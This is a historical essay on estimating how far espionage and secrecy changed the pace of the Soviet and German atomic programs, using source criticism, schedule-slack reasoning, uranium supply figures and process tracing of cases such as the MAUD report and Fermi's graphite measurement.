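3. Prefer documents from the time to memories. Sudoplatov was recalling events half a century old, with a son prompting him and co-authors polishing the result. The Federation of American Scientists counts six points at which exaggeration can enter such a memoir, from the agent's first report to the publisher's publicity. Documents have faults too. An officer writing to Stalin in 1945 had strong reasons to please him, and the preface to Sudoplatov's own book warns that even the most secret papers of the period often contain gross falsifications. Khariton and Smirnov add that the Soviet Union, unlike the United States, kept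 no historical record of its project. The surviving papers are best for establishing what arrived and when, which is enough to rule out some claims. A document that reached Moscow in 1945 can't have saved anybody time in 1943.

4. Give extra weight to statements that hurt the speaker, after working out what would have hurt him at that moment. Khariton's two or three years counts for more because he gave it in the middle of a quarrel with the intelligence veterans. The same figure from Yatskov would count for much less. And a concession is evidence of sincerity only. Khariton could be entirely honest and still wrong about how long his team would have taken.

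5. Look for the reasoning, and if there is any, redo it. The Joint Committee's analogy fails when one asks what the Soviets were short of. Khariton's figure, if it does rest on the 1951 test, can be adjusted up or down as historians learn more about that design and the plutonium supply. Dean's range, as reported, gives a later estimator nothing to correct.

6. Trace figures that agree back to their origins before counting them as separate votes. The television program's "at least two years" and Khariton's "two or three" both come from Arzamas-16, within a year or so of each other, and Khariton took part in both. Dean and the Joint Committee's staff drew on the same spy cases in the same city. Other estimates, such as Carnegie Quarterly's 1951 or 1952 and the two years that Ord credits to Richard Rhodes, need the same check, because anyone who starts from the Soviet design of 1951 will get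 about two years. The published figures that look back on the spying run from one year to three, and there may be only two or three independent judgments behind them.

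## Finding the step that set the pace: Soviet uranium and industry

Most of these figures are judgments about how much work the stolen information saved. To estimate how much earlier the test happened as a result, an estimator has to subtract any extra time the work could have taken without delaying the test, which requires knowing which step determined the test's date.

### An invented project

The numbers in this example are invented. A country has one team design a weapon while another produces the material for it. Once both are ready, a third team takes four months to assemble the weapon. With stolen information, the design takes 30 months. The material takes 44, so assembly ends in month 48. The design is finished 14 months before anyone needs it, and those 14 months are its slack.

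Without the stolen information, the designers might need 40 months. They would still finish before the material arrived, and the weapon would still be ready in month 48, so the spies would have saved ten months of design work without shortening the project. If the designers needed 54 months, the material would arrive before they finished, and the project would end in month 58. In that case the spies would have saved 24 months of design work and shortened the project by ten months.

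If the country finds a better mine and can produce the material in 32 months, it finishes in month 36 with the information. Without the information, the design takes longer than the material, and the country finishes in month 44 or 58.

| Design time without the information | Months saved if material takes 44 months | Months saved if material takes 32 months |
|---|---|---|
| 40 months | 0 | 8 |
| 54 months | 10 | 22 |

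In the table, the information is worth the design time it saves minus the slack in the design, or zero if the slack is greater. The slack is 14 months with the slow mine and two months with the fast one.

The spies stole the same documents in all four cases, but how much time the documents saved depended on the supply of uranium ore. So the value of secrecy depends on who controls the materials. If a government keeps its rival short of ore, stolen secrets save the rival less time, because it has to wait for the ore anyway.

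This also makes it hard to divide the credit between the two policies. Suppose that the designers need 54 months without the information, and that the material takes 44 months instead of 32 because of an embargo on ore. The rival finishes in month 36 with neither secrecy nor the embargo, and in month 58 with both, a delay of 22 months. If we add secrecy first, it accounts for all 22 months and the embargo adds nothing. If we add the embargo first, it accounts for 12 months and secrecy adds the other ten. Both calculations are correct, so the delay we attribute to secrecy depends on whether we assume the embargo was already in place.

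Using a single best guess for how long each task would take also makes information look less valuable than it is, because it ignores the chance that a task that seems to have time to spare turns out to be the slow one. Suppose the material takes 44 months and the estimator thinks it equally likely that the designers would have needed 40 months or 54. The information then saved either nothing or ten months, an average of five. An estimator who used only the average design time, 47 months, would put the saving at three.

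### The uranium Kurchatov did not have

In August 1945 Soviet officials did not know where the uranium for their bomb would come from. In his interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Holloway identifies this as a major difference from the American project, which could draw on ore from the Belgian Congo. The Soviets knew of undeveloped deposits in Central Asia and of an old mine at Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia that would not yield much.

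The wartime government ordered the creation of a uranium industry in November 1942, but little came of it. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) reports that in April 1945 the mines employed 565 people, including construction workers, and that donkeys and occasionally camels carried the ore along mountain paths in the Pamirs. Shamberg, an economist who had worked mostly in the Soviet Union, wrote the study for the US Air Force Academy from Russian publications that appeared after the Soviet collapse. Soviet metallurgists had delivered their first uranium ingot, weighing about a kilogram, in December 1944. Kurchatov needed about 50 tons of pure uranium metal for an experimental reactor.

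Kurchatov seems to have thought that everything else depended on uranium. Boris Chirkov, the secret police colonel who ran the Central Asian mines, recalled Stalin telling him that Kurchatov had assured the Politburo of a bomb within about five years if he could have uranium. Chirkov's memory isn't perfect. He connects the conversation with his appointment, which Shamberg dates to May 1945, but he also recalls Stalin discussing how few atomic bombs the Americans had, and in May they had none. Still, finding uranium was Chirkov's job, so he may well have remembered that part correctly.

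The British and Americans tried to make the shortage worse. Groves was already buying up the world's known ore. According to Holloway, American troops removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that was about to become Soviet territory, and Groves had bombers destroy a plant near Berlin that had made uranium metal for the German project.

Ord notes that low-grade ore is too common for anyone to control it for long, and the Soviets mined low-grade ore. By Shamberg's figures, Chirkov's organization processed 176,600 tons of ore in 1947 and got 66 tons of uranium, or about 2,700 tons of ore for each ton of uranium. Groves's purchases could not stop a country that was willing to process this much ore. But the Soviets had to build an industry to get what the Americans had been able to order, and that took time regardless of what the spies sent.

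### What the Neustadt find was worth

In May 1945 a Soviet mission went to Germany to see what was left of the German nuclear project. Two of its physicists, Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in Neustadt. The Germans had taken part of it from Belgium. The oxide reached the Soviet Union at the end of the year, and a plant near Moscow turned it into metal between June and November 1946. Kurchatov loaded 45 tons of uranium into his experimental reactor and started it on 25 December.

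This is the uranium that supposedly saved a year. The claim passed from Kurchatov to Khariton and from Khariton to Holloway, and nobody along the way seems to have explained it. It is possible to test it, though, because Shamberg gives the annual output of the mines, in tons of uranium:

| Year | Soviet Central Asia | Eastern Europe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | unknown | 60 | at least 60 |
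| 1947 | 66 | 209 | 275 |
| 1948 | 136 | 447 | 583 |
| 1949 | 200 | 979 | 1,179 |
| 1950 | 258 | 1,623 | 1,881 |

Without the German oxide, Kurchatov would have had to wait for uranium from the mines. Those in Eastern Europe delivered about 60 tons during 1946, enough for a 45-ton reactor if the refiners wasted little. If they had needed another six months to turn the last of it into metal, the reactor would have started in the middle of 1947. On these figures, the oxide saved about half a year. It could have saved a whole year if the refiners lost a lot of uranium, which Kurchatov could judge better than we can.

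It is less clear how much the find sped up the first bomb test. Kurchatov had put engineers to work on the much larger production reactor in March 1946, nine months before the experimental one ran, so a delay to the experimental reactor might not have delayed the production reactor by the same amount. But his team used the experimental reactor to settle the size and operating conditions of the production reactor, and could not have gone without it for long. So the find probably brought the first test forward by less than the time it saved on the experimental reactor.

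The uranium's value also depended on when the Soviets found it. A hundred tons was enough in 1945 for a reactor they could not otherwise have built, but in 1949 it would have been about one month's supply.

### When the pace-setting step moved

The supply grew so fast because the Soviets discovered very large deposits in 1946 in the Erzgebirge, the mountains between East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and sent many people to mine them. According to Holloway, more than 600,000 people worked for the Soviet program in 1951. About 200,000 of them mined uranium in Eastern Europe, mostly in East Germany, and over 100,000 prospected and mined in the Soviet Union, so about half the workforce was looking for uranium or mining it. Another 200,000 or more worked in construction, and only about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory and the plants.

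Construction workers at the uranium enrichment site in the Urals began in December 1945 with almost no machinery, and Shamberg writes that most of it did not arrive until 1948 and 1949. About 45,000 people, most of them prisoners, built the plutonium complex, also in the Urals, in 1947 and 1948. Bukharin, in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, puts the number of prisoners there in late 1947 at over 20,000. A factory in Moscow had to replace all its equipment to make graphite pure enough for a reactor. Managers could learn from espionage what purity to aim for, but they had to get the equipment by other means.

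By the time the production reactor was ready, in June 1948, a shortage of uranium was probably no longer delaying the Soviet program. The mines had delivered at least 335 tons by the end of 1947, in addition to the German stock. American analysts estimated that loading two reactors like those at Hanford would take about 200 tons, according to *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, a memoir by Lowenhaupt, who worked in the American office that tracked the Soviet uranium supply. The Soviets had a single reactor with less than half the power of one at Hanford. Some of their uranium was still in ore or was lost in refining, but the supply exceeded the reactor's needs by a fair margin.

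After that the test was waiting for plutonium. Shamberg's dates for the last fourteen months are as follows:

- June 1948: the production reactor reaches full power.
- January 1949: after several breakdowns, the operators shut the reactor down for major repairs. In the same month the designers finish solving the problems of the bomb's design.
- February 1949: the plant that separates plutonium from the reactor's used uranium delivers its first product.
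- Late March 1949: the reactor restarts.
- April 1949: metallurgists make their first small piece of plutonium metal, weighing less than nine grams.
- Early August 1949: the plutonium parts of the bomb are ready.
- 29 August 1949: the test.

Holloway says that trouble at the reactor closed it for a year. But the test came only fourteen months after the reactor started, so a year's closure would have left about two months to make the plutonium. Shamberg's figure of two or three months is more believable, though Holloway may have been counting the earlier stoppages as well.

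The Soviets tested the bomb less than four weeks after shaping its plutonium, whereas the design had been finished for seven months, as one would expect if plutonium determined the date. The reactor repairs therefore mattered much more than an equally long delay in the design work would have. Even so, they may not have delayed the test by the full two or three months, because the separation plant could process uranium used in the reactor before the shutdown.

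The bomb designers missed their 1947 deadline, but this does not seem to have delayed the test at all. In June 1946 the government ordered them to have experimental bombs built by September 1947. In February 1948 it conceded that unforeseen difficulties had made them miss the date, and gave them until March 1949. They finished the design in January 1949, about sixteen months after the original deadline for the bomb itself. If they had met that deadline, they would still have had to wait almost two years for plutonium.

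These dates allow a rough calculation of what the stolen design was worth. Shamberg reports that according to several Russian publications, it saved Soviet scientists a year of work. If the designers had taken a year longer, they would first have used up their seven months of slack and then held up the test for the remaining five. The slack may have been smaller than that, because the designers spent January to August testing the bomb's components and may have needed all of that time. With no slack, the whole year counts. So a year of design work comes out as somewhere between five and twelve months on the date of the test. (It could come out lower still if the designers took their time because they knew there was no plutonium, but with Beria in charge this seems unlikely.)

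The same correction applies to Khariton's two or three years if, as seems likely, he was thinking mainly of his own laboratory's work. Subtracting up to seven months leaves between seventeen months and three years. That is still much more than five months, and the difference comes almost entirely from disagreement about how long the design would have taken without help, which knowing the slack doesn't resolve.

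British and American intelligence officers saw that the best way to interfere with the Soviet program was through its materials. In 1947 the American command in Europe stopped shipments of the vacuum pumps and special steel that the Bitterfeld plant needed to make pure calcium for the Soviets. Lowenhaupt doubted whether this slowed the Soviet program at all, though it forced factories in the Soviet bloc to start making these goods themselves. In 1948 the two services planned to secretly contaminate the calcium so that uranium made with it would stop a reactor from working. The plant then stopped purifying calcium for a year, probably because the Soviets had started to do it at home, and the agent assigned to carry out the plan lost his nerve. The Soviets tested their bomb before anyone could try again.

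### Rhodes's two years

Richard Rhodes's estimate that espionage saved the Soviets two years rests on when they learned about plutonium. Spies told them about it in March 1943. Otherwise they would have read about it in the Smyth Report in August 1945, 29 months later. The estimate therefore assumes that the Soviets made good use of nearly all of that time.

Kurchatov saw the point immediately. On 22 March 1943 he wrote to Mikhail Pervukhin, a senior official who oversaw the project, by hand and in a single copy. He explained that if the new element, plutonium, behaved like uranium-235, they could make it in a "uranium boiler", his term for a reactor, and use it for a bomb. From that year on he treated producing plutonium as his main task.

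Learning about plutonium may not have sped up the Soviet program, because Kurchatov had no uranium for a reactor. The government had ordered the creation of a uranium industry four months before his note on plutonium, since a uranium bomb would also have needed ore. Two years after the note, the industry still had only 565 workers. So the news about plutonium neither started the search for ore nor visibly sped it up. If Kurchatov had first heard of plutonium in August 1945, the uranium oxide from Neustadt would still have reached him at the end of that year.

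In the meantime, his group got a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles, running in Moscow in September 1944 and used it to make a few millionths of a gram of plutonium. They also worked out how pure the uranium metal had to be, and by August 1945 the Moscow factory was producing graphite for the experimental reactor. This work was useful, but it is hard to believe that the much larger program of late 1945 would have needed two years to do it. Some of it might have happened anyway, since Ord points out that every country started designing reactors before it had the idea of a plutonium bomb. On this view, most of the 29 months were absorbed by slack in the schedule.

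Those who defend a large figure can reply that the information not only gave the Soviets a head start but also told them which routes to take. In July 1943 Kurchatov reviewed 237 American reports that spies had obtained. According to Shamberg, 55 of them were about the chemistry of uranium and included data on making the pure metal, 29 were about graphite reactors, and only ten were about the design of a uranium bomb. So a good part of the stolen information concerned the production of materials, which was the slow part of the project. In the invented example, the information helped only the designers. But information that speeds up production of the material saves time even when the designers have slack, so the uranium objection is much weaker in that case.

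There is some evidence that spying did help. Soviet specialists have been proud of solving the problem of producing uranium metal in six months, when the Americans had needed 23. But they had Nikolaus Riehl as well as the stolen reports. Riehl had run the production of uranium metal for the German project, went to the Soviet Union at the end of the war and became the only German made a Hero of Socialist Labor. Nobody can tell from these figures alone how much of the 17-month difference was due to Riehl and how much to the spies.

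The Soviets could have delayed their program by choosing the wrong type of reactor. The two main substances for slowing a reactor's neutrons were graphite and heavy water, a rare form of water. Shamberg notes that heavy-water reactors needed ten to fifteen times less uranium, which must have appealed to Soviet planners, who had almost none. But the Soviet laboratory working on these reactors did not complete even an experimental one until April 1949, and Lowenhaupt puts the date at 1951. If Kurchatov had relied on heavy water alone, he would have had no plutonium in 1949.

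Without spies, he might have chosen the wrong route in 1943. That would have wasted two years of a small group's work, but he could have corrected the mistake in August 1945, when the Smyth Report described American reactors. He did not yet have the uranium for a reactor of any kind. For the choice of route, the published report could therefore have replaced most of what the spies supplied. It was less of a substitute for their reports on uranium chemistry, because it included less of that detail.

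It could not do the same for the design of the bomb. Holloway says that intelligence from Los Alamos told the Soviets about a property of plutonium that was new to them, because they had no samples to measure. Plutonium needs implosion because of this property. Without the warning, Soviet designers would presumably have discovered it from their own plutonium, but they had only the first few thousandths of a gram in about 1947. They might have spent the time until then on a design that could not work.

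Information of this kind changes the order of the tasks as well as their length. In the invented project, the designers and the producers worked at the same time. Suppose that without the information the design still takes 30 months, but the designers cannot begin the last 20 until they have the material. The material arrives in month 44, so the designers finish in month 64 and the assemblers in month 68. The project finishes 20 months later than the original month 48, although no task takes longer.

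The Soviet case would have been milder, because a few thousandths of a gram are enough for some measurements and the designers would not have had to wait for enough material for a bomb. The laboratories at Arzamas-16 opened in the spring of 1947 and finished the design in January 1949, with the American description to work from. If the designers had learned only in 1947 or 1948 that they needed implosion, and then worked without the description, they would probably have finished in 1950 or 1951.

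The two-year estimate may be about right, but the date Kurchatov heard about plutonium is weak evidence for it, because the shortage of uranium used up most of that head start. A better case for the estimate starts from what Fuchs delivered in 1945, and it depends on how long Khariton's group would have needed to discover and solve the problem with plutonium on their own.

### Calculating the delay from a network of tasks

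The reasoning so far has used a few tasks and simple arithmetic. A fuller version lists every task in the project, with its duration and the tasks that must come before it, then computes the earliest possible finish. An analyst could estimate the value of information by running this calculation twice, once with the durations the program achieved and once with the longer durations and extra dependencies it would have faced without the information.

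The American officers who tracked the Soviet program in the 1940s worked roughly like this. Lowenhaupt recalls that his superiors came from the Army Corps of Engineers, where officers listed the tasks in a job, worked out the least time those tasks could take, and then judged how long the delays were likely to be. He looked for the bottlenecks. In June 1947 the office applied the method to the Soviet bomb. The analysts assumed that the Soviets had at most a very small reactor and would proceed from there as fast as the Americans had. This gave them a worst-case date of January 1950.

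The analysts applied a sound enough method to poor inputs. They thought the first Soviet reactor had started in the middle or second half of 1947, which was at least about six months too late. They also kept underestimating Soviet uranium. In mid-1949 they put the Soviet total at probably 850 tons and possibly 1,320. Shamberg's output figures come to about 1,500 tons by then, assuming that half of the 1949 output arrived in the first half of the year.

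Operations researchers have since built much more detailed models. *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon* (2006), by Harney and colleagues, represents a hypothetical national program as a network of tasks and computes its fastest schedule. *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (2009), by Brown and colleagues, adds to the same case an opponent with limited means who tries to delay completion. The project's managers can see what the opponent does and reschedule around it, so the model searches for the interference that causes the most delay after they adjust. The main finding was that one task common to all the alternative ways of enriching uranium remained a weak point however much the opponent could spend.

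Letting the managers respond improves on the invented example, in which every duration was fixed. Soviet managers responded all the time. When uranium was short, they sent more people to the mines, and if the design had become the slow step, they would surely have moved scientists and money to it. A calculation that holds everything else constant will therefore tend to overstate the delay from removing one piece of information.

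The models' durations are expert estimates for a program that does not exist, so a delay that looks precise to the week may be wrong by a year. The models were also made to study interference with known tasks, such as an embargo or an attack on a plant, so their managers know from the start which tasks they face and in what order. When another country keeps its work secret, a program's managers have to find this out themselves, which may be most of the program's work. To use the network for Kurchatov without his spies, an estimator would have to add the tasks he would have undertaken by mistake, such as two years on the wrong bomb design, with no record of what those mistakes would have been.

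## Separating secrecy from everything else that changed

If researchers can't list the mistakes Kurchatov would have made without his spies, they might instead compare the Soviet program's pace before and after some information arrived. For 1945, that comparison has six confounders.

### What changed in 1945

| When | What happened | What the Soviet program could have gained |
|---|---|---|
| March to October | Spies reported on implosion, then sent a detailed description of the bomb | A design to copy |
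| From May | Soviet teams brought uranium oxide and about 200 specialists back from Germany | Material for a reactor, and experienced people |
| 6 August | The Americans bombed Hiroshima | Proof that a bomb works, and a reason to want one |
| 12 August | The Americans published the Smyth Report | An account of American plants and reactors |
| 15 August | The war ended | Scientists, factories and railways |
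| 20 August | Stalin signed his decree | First call on the country's resources |

(The dates for the spies are Ord's. Fuchs may have sent his description as early as June.)

Stalin signed the decree because of some of the other changes, so anyone who credits the decree must also explain why he signed it. That leaves five possible causes. If each could have happened or not, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations, and the record covers roughly two of them: spring 1945, before most of the causes had occurred, and autumn 1945, after all of them had. Comparing the two periods gives the combined effect of the five causes but doesn't show how much each contributed.

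In his interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Holloway says that in May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov asked Stalin for another 400 people, including support staff, to expand Kurchatov's laboratory over the following year. Soviet leaders were by then well informed about the Manhattan Project, according to Carnegie Quarterly, but felt no urgency even though the first American test was weeks away. If a lack of technical information had been keeping the program small, it should have grown quickly as the spies' reports came in during 1943 and 1944, but it grew slowly. The main change in August 1945 was that Stalin became willing to fund the program.

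Historians give different reasons for this. Ord stresses the proof that a bomb was feasible, while Holloway says Stalin was worried that only the Americans had one. Both could be true. The bomb was also more powerful than Stalin had reason to expect. Soviet agents had predicted a yield of 5 kilotons, and Ord puts the Hiroshima bomb's yield at about 13.

Three Soviet officials who attended the Potsdam conference in July later recalled Stalin saying there that the project would have to speed up. If they remembered correctly, he had decided this before Hiroshima. But witnesses to his brief exchange with Truman about the new weapon disagree about whether Stalin said anything, and Holloway thinks Hiroshima surprised him.

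The hydrogen bomb case separates the two reasons a little better. In the summer of 1949 Soviet physicists concluded that such a bomb was probably possible and recommended that Beria go ahead, but he did nothing. At the start of February 1950 American newspapers reported Truman's decision to build one. Beria immediately asked for draft decrees, which Stalin signed around February 24. Truman had revealed no technical information, and he hadn't proved that the weapon would work, because the Americans didn't have one either. Beria was also less busy after the atomic test of August 1949, but he had let five months pass since then. A rival's public commitment seems to have been enough to get the Soviets started.

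This may not carry over to 1945. Stalin had known from his spies since early 1942 that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb, and he hadn't hurried to build his own. But Beria distrusted the spies' reports, which were about an ally and came in the middle of a war.

The Americans could not have bombed Hiroshima in secret. An estimate of the effect of secrecy after August 1945 should therefore compare histories with and without secrecy in which the bombing happened and had the same effect on Stalin. Otherwise the estimate would include a change that no rule about publication could have prevented.

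### The Smyth Report

Anyone could buy the Smyth Report. Arms Control Wonk's *The Smyth Report* (2011) mentions a copy that cost its owner thirty-five cents, and describes the report as part history and part elementary physics text. Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist, dated it 1 July 1945, before the first bomb test. According to Bernstein, Groves wanted the report partly to account for the money he had spent.

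Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* records that, at the start of the American work, a government committee recommended buying four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide to measure how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, and that the army and navy made a first payment of $6,000. A country starting from nothing could have learned from this what the Americans had thought worth measuring.

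Ord thinks the report would have greatly helped many other programs but was of relatively little use to the Soviets, because they already knew much of what was in it. They used it mainly to confirm espionage reports, which were sometimes unreliable.

This overlap can mislead an estimator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that either the spies' reports or the Smyth Report alone would have saved the Soviets ten months of work on reactors, and that having both saved eleven. Removing either source while keeping the other would then delay the Soviets by only one month. An estimator who tests each source separately will conclude that neither mattered much, although together they saved almost a year.

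The two separate estimates can also add up to more than the total benefit. This would happen if Soviet officials would have ignored the stolen reports until an official American publication confirmed them, because removing either source would then lose most of the benefit. Which error is more likely depends on how far Soviet officials trusted their spies, and the dates of events in August 1945 don't show that.

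### Following one report from arrival to use

Researchers who have a single case and several possible causes often use process tracing. They take one piece of information and write out the steps it would have to go through to affect the result. Someone has to receive it, a person able to judge it has to read and believe it, and somebody has to change what they are doing. Then the researchers work out what they would expect to find at each step under each explanation, and check the record.

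A finding helps us choose between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other. If it is four times as likely under one, it multiplies the odds in favor of that explanation by four. Even a striking finding leaves the odds unchanged if it is equally likely under both.

The MAUD report is a good case because it arrived early and lay unused. In it, British physicists concluded that a bomb would need about twenty-five pounds of highly enriched uranium and might take two or three years. Historians usually name John Cairncross, the private secretary of a British minister, as the spy who passed it on, though OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a history from the US Department of Energy, notes that he denied it in 1993. Sources also differ on whether word reached Moscow in September or October 1941. Neither doubt affects the first step much, since Holloway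 says the Russian translation of the report given to Kurchatov has now been published.

Kurchatov didn't see the MAUD report until October or November 1942, about a year after it arrived. He judged that very good physicists had written it and that a bomb was much more feasible than the Soviets had thought. Stalin had already ordered the small wartime project on 28 September, so Kurchatov's reading of the report can't have caused the order. Holloway traces the order to information about German work on a bomb, which reached Stalin by another route.

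There are several ways to explain the lost year:

| If the obstacle was | In late 1941 we should expect | In September 1942 we should expect |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of the information | Work to begin soon after the report arrives | Work already under way |
| The German invasion | Nothing | Nothing, with the battle of Stalingrad going on |
| Distrust of the spies | Nothing | An order, if a second source confirms the danger |
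| *What happened* | *Nothing* | *An order for a small project, after news from a second source* |

The first explanation fails. The idle months of 1941 don't help us choose between the other two, the German invasion and distrust, because we should expect them either way. Stalin's order for a small research project in September 1942, during the battle of Stalingrad, does help. Suppose he had a 10 percent chance of signing it if the invasion was the main obstacle, and a 40 percent chance if distrust was. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now favor distrust by four to one. These percentages are guesses, and a defender of the invasion explanation could reply that such a project cost little even in wartime, whereas in October 1941 the Germans were approaching Moscow. The invasion certainly mattered after the order, since Kurchatov could recruit people only very slowly.

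The same report also lay unused in Washington. Ord recounts that Lyman Briggs, who ran the American uranium committee, filed it away without showing it to his scientists, and that nobody noticed until the physicist Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain to ask why the Americans hadn't answered. Ord estimates that Moscow had a summary about as early as the American scientists did, or slightly earlier. Unlike the Soviets, Briggs had no German army approaching and no reason to suspect a trap, so part of the Soviet delay may also have happened simply because a busy official didn't grasp what he had been sent.

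If distrust was the obstacle, secrecy was responsible for more of the lost year than it first appears, because it made true information hard to believe even after it had leaked. Beria could suspect the report was a trap because it came through a spy in London. If the British had published it, he might still have been suspicious, but he couldn't have kept it from Soviet physicists, who would have read it in 1941 and could have pressed the government to act.

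### Checking what the spies sent

Beria remained suspicious after the MAUD report. Carnegie Quarterly quotes a KGB officer who recalled that Beria feared the enemy was trying to draw the Soviets into "work which had no future". Kurchatov had to hide the intelligence material from his colleagues, so he introduced ideas from it in meetings and seminars, and the physicists then did the research themselves.

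A stolen result that scientists have to repeat before they can use it saves at most the time they would have needed to find it, minus the time they spend checking it. If a result takes twelve months to discover and five to check, the theft saves at most seven. Repeating the work is usually quicker than doing it the first time, because nobody spends months on approaches that fail. Kurchatov told Pervukhin that the intelligence let his scientists "bypass many very labor-intensive phases" of the work.

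One of those phases is clear in the record. A reactor needs uranium and a moderator, the substance that slows the neutrons, and the obvious arrangement is to mix the two evenly. Soviet physicists calculated in 1940 that an even mixture would work only with enriched uranium, which they could not make. They seem to have concluded that they could not build a reactor. Ord writes that in 1943 they learned through espionage that the Americans and British were working on reactors with natural uranium. They reconsidered the even mixture and almost immediately found that lumps of uranium spaced out in a lattice would work.

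Process tracing gives a much stronger result here than for the MAUD report. We know what the physicists believed beforehand, what they learned, and that they changed their minds at once. The war was still going on, and they had no new experiments to explain the change. Learning that others thought it possible was enough to make them look again. It's harder to say how long they would otherwise have stayed wrong. Three years passed between the mistake and the correction, but the German invasion had stopped nearly all their work for much of that time, and Fermi and Szilard had each seen the problem with the even mixture in July 1939. The uranium shortage also meant that an earlier correction would not have given them a reactor right away.

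### A secret that failed in 1939

Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and had worried about it ever since. After the discovery of fission, he tried to stop physicists outside the dictatorships from publishing anything that would show a chain reaction was possible. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how close he came. By early April 1939, Szilard and his friends had won over physicists in New York and Washington and had promises of support from Britain, but they still needed the French team under Frédéric Joliot.

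The French refused. They had seen a news agency's mistaken claim that an American group had already announced similar results, and they doubted that everyone would keep to a pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees. On 22 April *Nature* printed their estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons, enough for a chain reaction.

The French paper's effects are easy to trace. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and, independently, two others wrote to the War Office. Ord dates a secret German meeting on fission to 29 April, a week after the paper, and a secret army project followed immediately. The paper may also have prompted Soviet physicists to write to their Academy of Sciences.

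We can be fairly confident that the publication brought these programs forward, but probably not by much. Weart says that only the French and the Columbia University group were doing the necessary experiment at the time. If both had kept quiet, German physicists would still have had good reason to try it themselves. Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of a chain reaction within about a week of one another after hearing of fission. Silence would have delayed the programs only until somebody else did the measurement, which might have been only months later.

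### The graphite secret

A year later Szilard got his way. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made graphite a promising moderator. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish. Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd, but George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, took Szilard's side and asked Fermi to keep the result secret, which he did.

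The German physicists Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen did their own measurement in January 1941 and concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons to be useful. The German program came to rely on heavy water, which it never had enough of. Weart writes that if Fermi's value had been published, "the course of World War II might conceivably have been changed."

"Conceivably" is the right word, because several things would have had to go differently for Germany to get a bomb out of it.

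First, German physicists would have had to notice Fermi's paper. Ord points out that the Soviets correctly worked out how good a moderator graphite was and published the result in the *Physical Review* in 1940, but the countries that could have used it seem not to have noticed. This is close to a natural experiment, since the same information appeared in the journal where Fermi would probably have published. The match is imperfect because German physicists would have paid more attention to Fermi, who had just won a Nobel Prize, and because the Soviets still believed that a graphite reactor needed enriched uranium, which made their result less exciting. Still, if German physicists missed the Soviet paper, they could have missed Fermi's too.

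Second, the Germans would have needed graphite pure enough to use. The usual account is that Bothe botched his graphite experiment. Heisenberg, who had an interest in blaming someone else, said in 1967 that air between the graphite blocks had spoiled it. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) checked this explanation by simulating the experiment with modern data.

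Physicists measure neutron absorption in millibarns, and a lower number is better in a reactor. Bothe got 9.2 for his graphite. He burned a sample, measured the absorption of the ash, and subtracted 1.7 for impurities, which left 7.5 for carbon itself. The modern value is about 3.2. He had subtracted too little because boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly, escapes when graphite burns. Nobody fully understood this until the 1950s, and a colleague's test had also failed to find any boron.

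Several months later Wilhelm Hanle found boron in the same make of graphite. When Park and colleagues included the impurities Hanle found in their simulation, they got 7.7 millibarns for the graphite as a whole. They also got 7.7 from Bothe's raw data after correcting another figure that he, like Fermi, had taken from earlier work. The two values differ by less than one percent. If air had made up even one percent of the pile, the result would have been 17.7, so Heisenberg's explanation is wrong.

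The American graphites fell between 4.1 and 5.5 on the same corrected scale. Bothe was therefore right about the graphite he had, though he was mistaken about carbon itself. The Americans owed their advantage mostly to an unusually pure raw material, a petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. The German manufacturer had also used American petroleum coke until imports stopped in January 1940, and later had to make do with products made from coal. Park and colleagues conclude that giving up on graphite was rational.

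If they are right, the embargo on coke hurt the Germans more than the secrecy about carbon. It is fair to object that Bothe would have seen from Fermi's number what the trouble was, and could then have demanded better material. But the program got much the same clue from Hanle's measurement in 1941 and still gave up on carbon in February 1942. That clue was weaker than a published paper would have been, because Hanle's instruments were at the limit of what they could detect and Bothe apparently never heard of the result directly.

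Third, the German government would have had to want a bomb badly enough. The historian Mark Walker, who studied the program's secret reports, concluded that its scientists did their best, but that a new weapon had little priority while Germany seemed to be winning. When the war turned in early 1942, the army had to concentrate on the short term. Holloway adds that the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked Heisenberg that year how much money he needed. Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer decided the physicists weren't serious. Ord notes that the German physicists mostly tested layered reactors and didn't try a lattice until February 1945, weeks before Allied troops arrived.

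The low priority is the strongest objection to Weart's suggestion, but it isn't entirely separate from secrecy. OSTI reports that German physicists heard only rumors of an Allied bomb project. If Hitler's government had known how much the Americans were spending, it might have spent more itself, as Stalin did in 1950 after Truman's announcement. So secrecy about the Manhattan Project's size could have mattered more than secrecy about carbon. But Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project*, points out that Germany's failure to build a bomb is weak evidence about what the Germans knew, because they might have had good information and not believed it, or not passed it to the right people.

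### Putting a number on Szilard's secrecy

Nobody can calculate how long secrecy delayed Germany's program, because the program never produced a bomb and there is no completion date to start from. The question has to be how much more likely Germany would have been to build a bomb before its defeat in May 1945 if Fermi had published.

Suppose an estimator gives even odds that the Germans would have read and believed Fermi's paper. If they had, they might have had a one in three chance of getting enough pure graphite. With the graphite, the chance that the government would have paid for a full program might be one in four, and the chance that a full program would have produced a bomb in time might also be one in four. The product is one in 96, or about one percent. These numbers are all invented, but anyone who thinks keeping the paper secret decided the war has to explain which of them should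 be close to one.

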